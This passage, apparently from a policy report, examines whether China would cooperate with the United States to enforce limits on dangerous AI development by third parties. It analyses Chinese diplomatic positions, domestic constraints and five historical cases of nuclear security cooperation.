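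The same 2023 paper, however, calls for joint work to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs from misusing AI. Chinese doctrine therefore treats a gang with a stolen model very differently from a foreign government's laboratory, which is covered by the principle of sovereign equality. The narrow partnership that Bessent described in May fits Chinese texts fairly well, but MIRI's plan fits them badly because it would stop governments too.

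Technological self-reliance is the remaining source of friction. Chinese leaders often say that a backward country gets beaten, so they treat catching up in technology as national revival as well as good business. The five-year plan devotes one of its eighteen parts to self-reliance in science and technology and promises "extraordinary measures" in fields such as AI, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the goal to insulating China from American export controls. Limiting China's own training runs would directly contradict this aim. Policing outsiders would conflict with it only if enforcement relied on the chip supply that American, Taiwanese and Dutch companies control, because China would then be helping to strengthen the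 system it is trying to escape.

### Refusing a G2

The American economist C. Fred Bergsten first proposed a G2 of the United States and China in 2005. Washington had rejected the phrase for at least a decade when Trump announced before the October 2025 meeting in Busan that "The G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" According to an AP report in Fortune (2025), the post delighted Beijing, which cares about its standing. Chinese officials have nonetheless refused the label for seventeen years, without ruling it out entirely.

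| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Premier Wen Jiabao, after a summit with the European Union | The idea of two powers running the world is baseless and wrong |
| November 2009 | Wen, to President Obama | China is a developing country, joins no bloc and thinks all nations should decide global issues; US–China cooperation can still play a unique role |
| May 2012 | State Councillor Dai Bingguo | No G2, but a "C2" of two countries in coordination is possible |
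| October 2025 | Xi, to Trump in Busan | Did not adopt Trump's term; said the two could jointly shoulder the responsibilities of major countries |
| March 2026 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | China does not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries" |
| October 2026 | Wang Yi | The two countries have the ability and the duty to govern AI together |

Wang gave the fullest recent refusal of a G2 in March, in an answer to reporters that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *Multipolarity is what the international landscape should look like* (2026). The Indian news agency PTI reported that he had been asked directly whether China would accept a G2. He said that the world has more than 190 countries and that China wanted an "equal and orderly multipolar world", in which even the smallest state counts as an equal member.

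Seven months later Wang sounded quite different. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) records him telling two American visitors that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI. Two governments that write rules for everybody are doing much of what a G2 would do. His two positions are compatible if the two powers draft the rules and other countries then adopt them through the United Nations, which may be what he meant. But he also had reason to be agreeable, since he was speaking to friendly Americans a month after Xi's visit to Washington.

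Refusing a G2 protects several Chinese interests. Wen's remark that China is still a developing country is also a reason for it to contribute less than a superpower would. A G2 would alarm Russia and the Europeans, and it would make Beijing answerable for Washington's actions. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, wrote that the May summit had already left other countries worrying about a "bilateral bargain over their heads".

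Some Chinese scholars would go further than the officials. Wang (2026), in *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*, reported that Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, had told a forum in Shenzhen that an "institutionalised" G2 could be a "structural guarantee" of peace. Zheng argued that a G2 already exists in practice and that the UN-centred governance system is fading. His speech commits nobody in government, but he gave it in public, so the idea is evidently not forbidden. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, takes the more usual line. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, supports working with Washington on loss of control over AI and on the danger that AI could strengthen terrorists, but still finds it necessary to say that none of this is meant to build "any form of a 'G2' model". He also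 wants to bring Britain, France and Russia into the promise to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

### Speaking for developing countries

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. The United States did not join. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation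 Organization* (2026) also lists Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos.

Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day and called WAICO China's answer to "the call of the Global South", the usual Chinese term for poorer countries. He warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Earlier that month he had offered China's industrialisation as a path that developing nations could follow, AP reported. Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025) had found it unclear how Beijing would act on its role as champion of the Global South. WAICO partly addresses that, but it is still mostly a forum and a package of aid. None of the reports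 mention a power to inspect or punish.

Several WAICO founders are plausible hosts for a third-party project, and acting against one would embarrass Beijing. For example, American analysts might find a laboratory belonging to Pakistan's army training a forbidden model. Pakistan gets most of its imported weapons from China and belongs to WAICO, which China created to give poorer states a voice in AI. If Beijing joined sanctions, every other member would learn that membership did not protect it from the same treatment. Pakistani officials could cite Xi's speech against him, and American officials, wanting to share the blame, might well announce that China had helped.

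Pakistan's dependence on China makes Beijing more persuasive there than Washington could be, and a private warning would do Beijing no public damage. China's role as a patron therefore hinders open punishment but helps it press host governments privately. The US, however, would have to take Beijing's word for what it had said.

Russia is a harder case because it has nuclear weapons and can veto any Security Council resolution, which rules out the UN approval that would make joint action respectable in China. The easiest case is a criminal group renting servers in a poor country whose government wants the group gone, since Beijing could present its help as a favour to the host country.

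### Conduct over chips, staff and visitors

Beijing complains about American chip controls, yet it has often turned down chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. In July 2025, soon after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security holes in the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials had told agents the more powerful H200 was not permitted, and few of the H200s that Washington licensed that year arrived.

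Chinese companies wanted many of these chips, so the pressure hurt firms the plan is supposed to help. That is good evidence that the leadership is serious about self-reliance. It also weakens the assumption that Washington could get Chinese help by offering chips. Second-rate chips might get very little in return, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid offering better ones. But Beijing may instead have refused the H20 and H200 to hold out for something better.

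Among other things, the regulator's complaint against Nvidia cited calls by American legislators for chips that report their location, which Cotton's bill would require. The regulator would have to accept such tracking in an enforcement partnership, but it has already treated it as a threat.

Beijing has also tightened control of the people who build AI. Since 15 September 2026, the government has been able to stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission for foreign trips. Bloomberg reported on 28 September that officials had begun telling some AI and chip founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission. 黃 (2026) notes in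 *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the report, that this is not a complete travel ban and that it is unclear whether every family faces the same rule.

One cause was Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, for about $2 billion. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting, reports that Beijing made Meta undo the purchase and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive companies. The case shows that Beijing will use its power over a company in a third country when it thinks Chinese technology is at stake, here to keep that technology from an American firm.

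In July, China's largest technology companies declined to meet a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and was making its first such visit in seven years. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that the delegates did meet Chinese officials, think-tank experts and business representatives. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the companies' refusal was "itself a data point". Analysts saw it as part of Beijing's selective approach to AI contacts, but there is no public evidence that Beijing ordered it. The companies had their own reasons to refuse. In 2024 the commission had urged Congress to fund a crash programme for human-level AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, and its visit coincided with an American accusation that Moonshot AI had improperly used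 Anthropic's models. An executive could reasonably fear that anything said in the meeting would be used in a sanctions proposal.

These measures reduce the informal contacts through which specialists come to trust each other, but they would not stop a partnership that Xi had approved, since the government can also permit the travel it restricts. Some contacts survive. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds of unofficial AI dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution since October 2019. These contacts involve scholars more than the engineers who would have to judge whether a foreign model was dangerous.

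### Secrecy rules

Chinese law makes sharing information with foreigners risky by default. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. A revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not formally secret but could do harm if leaked. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval.

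These laws constrain the officer who receives an American question on the incident channel, but not Xi, because the leadership can authorise what the laws forbid. An officer who answers without permission may have committed a crime if a superior later disapproves, but is unlikely to be prosecuted for replying late. American officials face similar rules about classified material, but they can consult lawyers, and their cases would be heard by courts that do not answer to the ruling party. A useful channel would need standing written permission to share a named list of facts.

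### Who could resist inside the system

The Ministry of State Security would have to give up the most, because it would be sharing information with the agencies it exists to counter. The CIA has been publishing videos in Mandarin that invite Chinese officials to become informants, so any officer who met Americans regularly would be an obvious suspect. The ministry has also spent several years using social media to warn the public about foreign spies, so a partnership with American intelligence would be awkward to explain, even to its own staff.

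China's armed forces have a record of avoiding American calls. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Military talks resumed after Xi and Biden agreed to them that November, which suggests that the leadership, rather than generals acting on their own, had been withholding contact to gain leverage. Xi has also removed many senior officers. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. The investigation could mean that no general is able to oppose Xi, or that Xi feared some might.

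Industry ministries have the clearest history of open resistance. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji offered large concessions in Washington to get China into the World Trade Organization. President Bill Clinton, worried about Congress, turned the offer down, and American officials then published a list of the concessions. Critics at home accused Zhu of selling out the country, and the telecommunications ministry fought the plan to let foreigners invest in its industry. An AI partnership would require such ministries to hand over sales records for Chinese chips and perhaps restrict open-weight models, which Xi has praised and which Chinese companies use to win customers abroad.

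Outsiders rarely see this while it is happening. When China's air force tested a new stealth fighter during US Defense Secretary Robert Gates's visit in January 2011, Gates thought that President Hu Jintao had not known about the flight. Biden said in 2023 that Xi had not known where the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States that year was. Either leader may have been unaware, or may have found it convenient to seem so. An American using the incident channel would have similar trouble interpreting silence from Beijing, which could mean that there was nothing to report, that somebody had ordered the information withheld, or that an office was still waiting for permission.

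### The case that Beijing could do it

Nationalism may restrain the Party less than it seems to, because the Party controls it. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Officials let students protest and even provided buses. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. This time the authorities kept students off the streets, and China released the American crew after eleven days. Jessica Chen Weiss, who compared the two cases, concluded that leaders allow protests when they want to look unwilling to compromise and stifle them when they want a settlement. In 2018, when Washington objected to the industrial plan "Made in China 2025", officials told state media to stop promoting it and carried on with the policy.

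China has also given up land without serious trouble at home. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, counted 23 territorial disputes involving the People's Republic and found that it had offered substantial compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the contested territory. His explanation, which bears on joint enforcement, is that leaders compromised most when they faced unrest in border regions such as Tibet, because they needed neighbouring governments to deny help to rebels. On this account, insecurity at home made the Party more willing to cooperate against armed groups. However, most of the neighbours were weaker than China, and censors would find it harder to hide a concession today than in 1960.

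Chinese police have also pursued criminals in poorer countries and boasted about it. After gunmen killed 13 Chinese sailors on the Mekong River in 2011, police hunted the drug lord Naw Kham through Laos and Myanmar until Lao forces caught him. A senior Chinese officer later told a newspaper that they had considered bombing his hideout with a drone before receiving orders to take him alive. In 2023 Myanmar handed China tens of thousands of suspects from online fraud compounds. The hosts consented and the United States was not involved, so neither case tests the hardest part of a partnership. But both show that the Party will use its police abroad against private groups, and the Chinese public does not seem to mind.

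China has no equivalent of an appropriations rider or a vote of 34 senators, so no court or legislature would stop Xi if he decided to share warnings with Washington. Propagandists can also portray cooperation as a victory. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators told Chinese readers that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Bessent told Americans the reverse in May. Each government can apparently present talks at home as proof of the other's weakness, although this would be harder with a visibly joint operation.

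The leadership has its own reasons to fear dangerous AI, since the Party depends on control and would have as much to lose as any government if a machine or a terrorist escaped it. In July, Xi asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN said that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI campaigns for an agreement and chose quotations that support one. Most of them call for a framework that includes all countries, often under the UN, and none propose acting by force or with Washington alone. Still, by saying this in front of its own officials, the government has prepared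 part of the justification it would need to do so. Xiao Qian's chapter in the Tsinghua volume comes closest to addressing the third-party problem. She warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and that neither country would benefit from this.

### A constraint, a bargaining claim or an excuse

When Chinese officials say that their people or their principles would not allow something, they may be telling the truth, bargaining for better terms, or making an excuse for a decision they made for other reasons. Each would lead to different behaviour. If the constraint were real, Beijing would give up something it wanted because of it. If officials were bargaining, they would soften the claim once the other side offered enough. If they were making an excuse, they would raise another objection as soon as somebody answered the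 first.

The best example of public anger constraining Beijing is its June 2008 agreement with Japan to jointly develop gas in part of the East China Sea. Chinese internet users called the deal a sell-out, and officials began stressing that one of the gas fields was entirely China's. Talks on a treaty to carry it out did not start until 2010, and Beijing suspended them that September after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler. The deal never recovered. Sceptics answer that China already controlled the disputed field and had little need of Japanese money, so public anger may only have given it a reason to keep what it had. Hu Jintao, China's leader at the time, was also weaker than Xi.

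The 1999 trade case suggests that domestic anger can delay an agreement without preventing it. Zhu's critics had the leaked list in April and the embassy bombing in May, yet China signed the agreement with Washington in November. The anger delayed the deal by some months and probably helped Chinese negotiators recover a few concessions. China's refusal of a G2 also seems partly negotiable. Officials have consistently rejected the label, which is easy to do, but they have repeatedly offered coordination under other names. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States must seek peaceful co-existence on this planet* (2025) quotes Wang as saying in March 2025 that no country should "fantasize that it can suppress China and maintain good relations" with it. This condition implies that relations could improve if the suppression stopped.

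China's own conduct makes some of its principles look like excuses. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing tiny amounts of certain Chinese minerals, even from one foreign country to another. It suspended the rule after the Busan meeting. Beijing opposes unilateral coercive measures on principle but had adopted one with worldwide reach, so it could probably find reasons to deny chips to a third party if it wanted to.

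Mistrust explains much of the rest without any appeal to legitimacy. China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, published an argument that both countries understand the dangers of AI but judge each proposal by whether it would help the other side. The curbs on chips, staff and company contacts fit this explanation, because a government that cared nothing for the century of humiliation might still impose them to avoid losing technology to a rival.

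Legitimacy therefore seems to limit the form of Chinese cooperation more than the fact of it. It would matter a great deal for a joint attack in a country that China calls a friend, and hardly at all for a private warning about a criminal gang. For most acts in between, the greater danger on the Chinese side is that the leadership agrees but its security organs share too little for the partnership to work. Washington could test China's stated objections by removing them in a small case, for example by proposing joint help to a WAICO member that had asked for it, with a report to the UN and no mention of a G2. If Beijing accepted, the objections were sincere, or at least ones it could give up. If it raised new ones, it probably had another reason for refusing. American officials would only be asking Xi what he meant when he told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries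 could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

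## Historical cases of security cooperation under hostile domestic politics

American and Chinese leaders have cooperated with hostile governments on nuclear weapons and nuclear power several times since the 1980s, and faced domestic interference each time. Four of the five cases below mainly concern American politics, and the last mainly Chinese politics. In the Iran and North Korea cases, the United States and China were also on the same side, trying to restrain a third country.

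### The weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

Contacts between American and Chinese bomb designers grew out of invitations from Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with discreet ties to China's weapons programme. His guests included scientists from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and some of them visited China's nuclear test site. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes these visits. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first went to China in March 1994 and found security at a nuclear institute in Beijing lax or absent. He wanted to stop bomb material going missing, the Clinton administration also wanted China's help with a treaty banning nuclear tests, and the Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked.

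A State Department official approved the US–China lab-to-lab programme by letter in July 1994, and the agencies and institutes also confirmed it by letter. Prindle (1998), who managed one laboratory's part in the programme when she wrote *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, notes that the United States sent China no money and that officials from six American agencies and offices supervised the work. In the main project, held near Beijing in the summer of 1998, the two sides demonstrated how to guard and count nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, alarms and software.

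American officials had limited the exchange before Congress took an interest. Hecker had hoped for broad scientific work like the programme he was running with Russian laboratories, but officials worried about spying and China's links to Pakistan, so they kept the exchange to safeguards and non-proliferation.

In June 1998 the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its missiles. That October it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China held details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. *China's Technology Acquisitions*, by the Congressional Research Service, says the committee's Republicans and Democrats approved its report unanimously. In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets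 from Los Alamos, and two days later the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later kept him in solitary confinement but never charged him with spying, and he went free after pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, wanted a "tourniquet" on the loss of bomb secrets to foreigners (Congressional Research Service, 2000).

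American agencies and members of Congress then discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the American laboratories altogether. No one has shown that the exchange itself leaked anything. An expert panel led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, concluded that China had obtained warhead information by espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs, but it also warned against losing the value of scientific contacts while protecting secrets. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper by staff at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, disputes the committee's suggestion that contacts were uncontrolled, saying that elaborate controls were in place from the start. The laboratories had an interest in saying so, as does Hecker. The Congressional Research Service notes that press reports named him among three employees whom the Energy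 Secretary wanted to discipline over the handling of the espionage case. But the panel, which did not work for the laboratories, took a similar view of the contacts to his.

Domestic politics in China hindered the attempt to restart the programme. From 2003 the Bush administration's head of nuclear security, Linton Brooks, tried to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". According to Hecker, Qian would not give way because the Chinese media had spread the Cox Report's claims and the public believed them. Some relatives of the men who built China's bomb seemed to think the men had copied it. The government held a gala and gave out medals to restore the scientists' standing. No American administration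 signed the letter, although Barack Obama, as a candidate in 2008, had endorsed resuming the exchanges.

Civilian cooperation recovered, and American and Chinese specialists improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic venues. A nuclear security training centre that grew out of their work opened in Beijing in 2016. The weapons designers stayed away from most of this cooperation, while China's weapons laboratories have kept working with Russia's. The United States therefore lost its best source of information about China's growing weapons complex.

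### The civil nuclear agreement, 1985 to 1998

President Ronald Reagan wanted a deal to sell China nuclear reactors to be the main achievement of his visit to Beijing in April 1984. The two governments signed it in July 1985. The United States gained a market and a way to draw China into the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, while China gained modern technology. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007) traces the almost 13 years that passed before the deal was implemented.

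Many members of Congress suspected China of helping Pakistan build a bomb. China had given spoken assurances that it would not spread nuclear weapons. Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a hearing that an American ambassador had reportedly written down his own understanding of these assurances and that Chinese officials had nodded. Congress passed a resolution, by 307 votes to 112 in the House, that let the nuclear cooperation agreement take effect but barred exports until the president certified that the checks on American equipment were effective, that China had supplied more information about its non-proliferation policy, and that a promise to consider Chinese requests favourably would not bind later decisions. Congress would then have 30 days in session to respond.

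Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. After the army killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and demanded a further certification. In 1996 reports emerged that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. Clinton later conceded that Washington had held back the agreement because of continuing questions about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme. Congress had blocked the deal in practice, but it was responding to Chinese conduct that also troubled presidents, and its conditions gave them a respectable reason to wait.

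Clinton wanted to put the nuclear cooperation agreement into effect in time for President Jiang Zemin's visit in October 1997. China joined one of the two main groups of nuclear exporters that month and promised in writing not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. Reactor makers led by Westinghouse lobbied for access to a market worth up to $50 billion. Sixty-two members of the House had asked Clinton not to certify, and in November the House voted 393–29 to lengthen its review from 30 days to 120, but that change never became law. Clinton certified in January 1998, and the review ended in March without Congress blocking the agreement.

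The agreement has proved durable since. In 2005 the House voted 313–114 for a spending clause that would have denied government loans for reactor sales to China, but negotiators removed it from the final law. Westinghouse won a contract for four reactors in 2007, worth an estimated $8 billion. In 2015 Obama sent Congress a new 30-year version of the agreement. Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton proposed a resolution against it, but the review period ended without a vote on the resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Trump's first administration sharply restricted nuclear exports to China in 2018 but left the agreement in place.

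The long delay also helped Washington obtain China's promise on Iran. China made the promise when it wanted the certification and Clinton could point to a sceptical Congress, which fits Putnam's argument that a small win-set can be a bargaining advantage. Beijing also had other reasons to improve relations, so Congress deserves only part of the credit.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 the Obama administration, along with China and four other powers, was close to an agreement under which Iran would limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. On 9 March Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that a deal without congressional approval would be a "mere executive agreement" and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". They were in effect telling Iran, as it decided whether to join,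 that the United States was unlikely to stay in the deal.

Congress was also writing a law to give itself a say. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had introduced a bipartisan review bill in February. When the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to rush it to a vote in early March, Democratic co-sponsors objected and forced him to back down, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group. An early draft of the bill, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), already required the president to send Congress any agreement, with its annexes, within five days. The Senate passed a softened version in May by 98 to 1. Cotton cast the only vote against it after failing to add a demand that Iran end its nuclear programme entirely, according to The Daily Signal's *Senate Votes to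 Give Congress Review Over Iran Nuclear Deal*.

The law gave Congress 60 days to reject the Iran nuclear deal that negotiators reached in July 2015, and the deal would go ahead if Congress did nothing. One of the bill's drafters reminded colleagues that it was written so that either approval or disapproval would need 60 votes in the Senate (Congressional Record, 2015). On 10 September, opponents of the deal got 58 votes to 42, two short of the 60 they needed. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted with the Republicans (Siegel, 2015, *Senate Democrats Block Vote to Reject Iran Nuclear Deal, Handing Obama Victory*). A last attempt a week later failed 56–42 (Ballotpedia, *Iran nuclear agreement*).

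As a treaty, the Iran nuclear deal would have needed 67 Senate votes if every senator took part, and it had 42. It survived because the review law required its opponents to assemble the votes to block it. Surviving gave the deal little protection, because it was a political commitment and Obama had used presidential waivers to lift many of the American sanctions. The review law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, refused to do so in October 2017. The Republican-controlled Congress chose not to restore the sanctions, but Trump restored them on 8 May 2018, although United Nations inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. Iran began exceeding those limits the next year.

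Iran accepted the deal despite clear warning signs in American domestic politics, perhaps partly because much of the benefit came early, including access to frozen money from January 2016. China and the United States jointly chaired the group redesigning Iran's Arak reactor so that it would produce much less plutonium for bombs. When the United States left the deal, Britain replaced it as co-chair and the work with China continued. The withdrawal ended American participation in a joint effort with China to limit a third country's dangerous technology, and Iran's other partners had to choose between keeping the deal and obeying American sanctions.

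### Nunn–Lugar

The programme to secure Soviet weapons began in Congress. After hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, feared that somebody would steal or sell Soviet warheads as the state fell apart. A larger aid plan had just failed because voters did not want to help Moscow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Nunn and Lugar then attached an amendment to the bill implementing a European arms treaty, allowing the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million from its existing budget. The Senate approved the amendment 86–8.

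Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid Russians to dismantle missiles, guard stored warheads and build a plant to destroy chemical weapons. The programme also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their soil. Its defenders changed their argument as conditions changed, presenting it first as an emergency response, then as a defence against the spread of weapons, and after the attacks of September 2001 as a way to keep bomb material from terrorists.

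Hostile legislators attached conditions to threat reduction aid. The president had to certify each year that a recipient was, among other things, keeping its arms control promises and investing its own money. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration could not certify Russia because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stalled for months until Congress let the president waive the requirement. Congress had also refused for two years to pay for building a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service lists the waiver among several standing disputes, along with Russia's reluctance to let Americans into its weapons sites.

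These disputes slowed the work but did not stop it, and Moscow did more to end it. On 10 October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement governing the programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012). Russia's economy had recovered, and an article in Arms Control Today described a relationship of donor and recipient that "grates on Russian nationalists". The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented a successor agreement as building on the old one, but Horner and Collina reported in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that some current and former congressional staff thought it was really the end of the programme. In December 2014, after Russia's seizure of Crimea, Russian officials told Americans that they would accept no more help with security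 at a number of nuclear sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Congress was restricting new spending on work in Russia that same month.

Nunn–Lugar shows that Congress can support security cooperation, but China today is a very different partner from Russia in 1992. Russia needed the money, and the Soviet threat seemed to be disappearing. Once Russia felt strong again, it came to see the arrangement as humiliating. A joint AI programme that cast Beijing as the junior partner would face the same problem from the start.

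### China and the sanctions on North Korea

China fought the United States in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and lost, by its own count, almost 200,000 people. It still has a defence treaty with North Korea. Even so, it voted for every Security Council resolution imposing sanctions on the North from the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006 until 2017. American and Chinese diplomats usually settled the text between themselves before the rest of the Council voted. Chinese leaders wanted to stop tests that gave Washington reasons to strengthen its forces nearby, but they did not want pressure so severe that the North collapsed and refugees crossed the border.

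China enforced sanctions on North Korea much less strictly than its votes in the UN Security Council implied. In March 2016 the Council banned most purchases of North Korean coal but allowed them for "livelihood purposes", and Chinese imports rose that year. Much of the trade passed through Dandong, a border city in Liaoning province, where jobs and local businesses depended on it. In August 2016 American prosecutors went to Beijing with evidence about a Dandong trader, Ma Xiaohong, who sat in the provincial legislature. Chinese police opened an inquiry into her company. The United States charged her in September, and China's Foreign Ministry objected to the United States applying its law to Chinese firms. Sharing information on a suspicious chip buyer might go in a similar way.

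Chinese opinion on North Korea was divided. In 2013 a Party journal suspended an editor, Deng Yuwen, after he wrote in a foreign newspaper that China should abandon North Korea. By 2017, censors left online a speech in which the historian Shen Zhihua called the North a potential enemy. People in north-eastern China had felt tremors from North Korea's nuclear tests, and some worried about radiation. But the Party still takes great pride in having fought the Americans in the Korean War, and Xi gave a major speech celebrating the war in 2020.

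Enforcement of sanctions on North Korea was strictest in 2017 and early 2018. China stopped buying North Korean coal, the UN Security Council capped oil deliveries, and Chinese imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90 percent in 2018. In December 2017, US Secretary of State Rex Tillerson disclosed that the two governments had discussed how to secure North Korea's nuclear weapons if the country collapsed. He had also assured Beijing that any American troops who crossed into the North would return to the South. These discussions are the closest the two governments are publicly known to have come to planning joint military action against a third party, though they only discussed a contingency.

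China eased its pressure on North Korea after that. Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, visited Xi in March 2018 and met Trump in June, while Trump was starting a trade war with China. United Nations investigators later described ships carrying North Korean coal into Chinese waters. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions. China never renounced the earlier resolutions, so the reversal has been partial and quiet.

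Local interests explain much of the leakage but not its timing, because Dandong's traders wanted business in 2017 as much as in 2019. Beijing enforced hard when Washington was threatening war and punishing Chinese banks, and relaxed when those threats faded and relations with Washington soured. Beijing's strategy therefore seems to have set the general level of enforcement, with domestic pressure lowering it further. In the United States, working with China against an American enemy was not controversial in itself. Members of Congress mostly complained that China did too little, and in 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 for a sanctions law that could punish foreign firms trading with North Korea, many of them Chinese.

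Some cooperation on North Korea went through unofficial channels that the Cox Report had left open. Hecker visited the North seven times between 2004 and 2010. After each trip he compared notes in Beijing with Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, and both men's governments received the results. In September 2007 a Chinese specialist joined American and Russian experts on a verification visit to the North's main nuclear complex.

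### Comparing the five

| Case | Who intervened, and how | Legal basis | Defenders at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | A House committee, through a spy scandal; then Chinese weapons officials, by refusing contact | Letters between agencies and institutes | Scientists and a few officials | Constrained from the start, reversed in 1999 |
| Civil nuclear agreement | Congress, through required certifications and sanctions | Agreement that Congress had reviewed and approved with conditions | Reactor makers | Blocked in practice until 1998, in use since |
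| Iran deal | Republicans in Congress, through a letter and a review law; then a new president | Political commitment and presidential waivers | Democrats | Survived Congress, reversed in 2018 |
| Nunn–Lugar | Congress, through certifications and funding limits; Russia, by declining to renew | American statute and a renewable agreement with Russia | Senators of both parties | Constrained, then ended after two decades |
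| North Korea sanctions | Chinese traders and local officials, through evasion; the leadership, by relaxing controls | Security Council resolutions | Chinese diplomats and some scholars | Constrained, partly reversed from 2018 |

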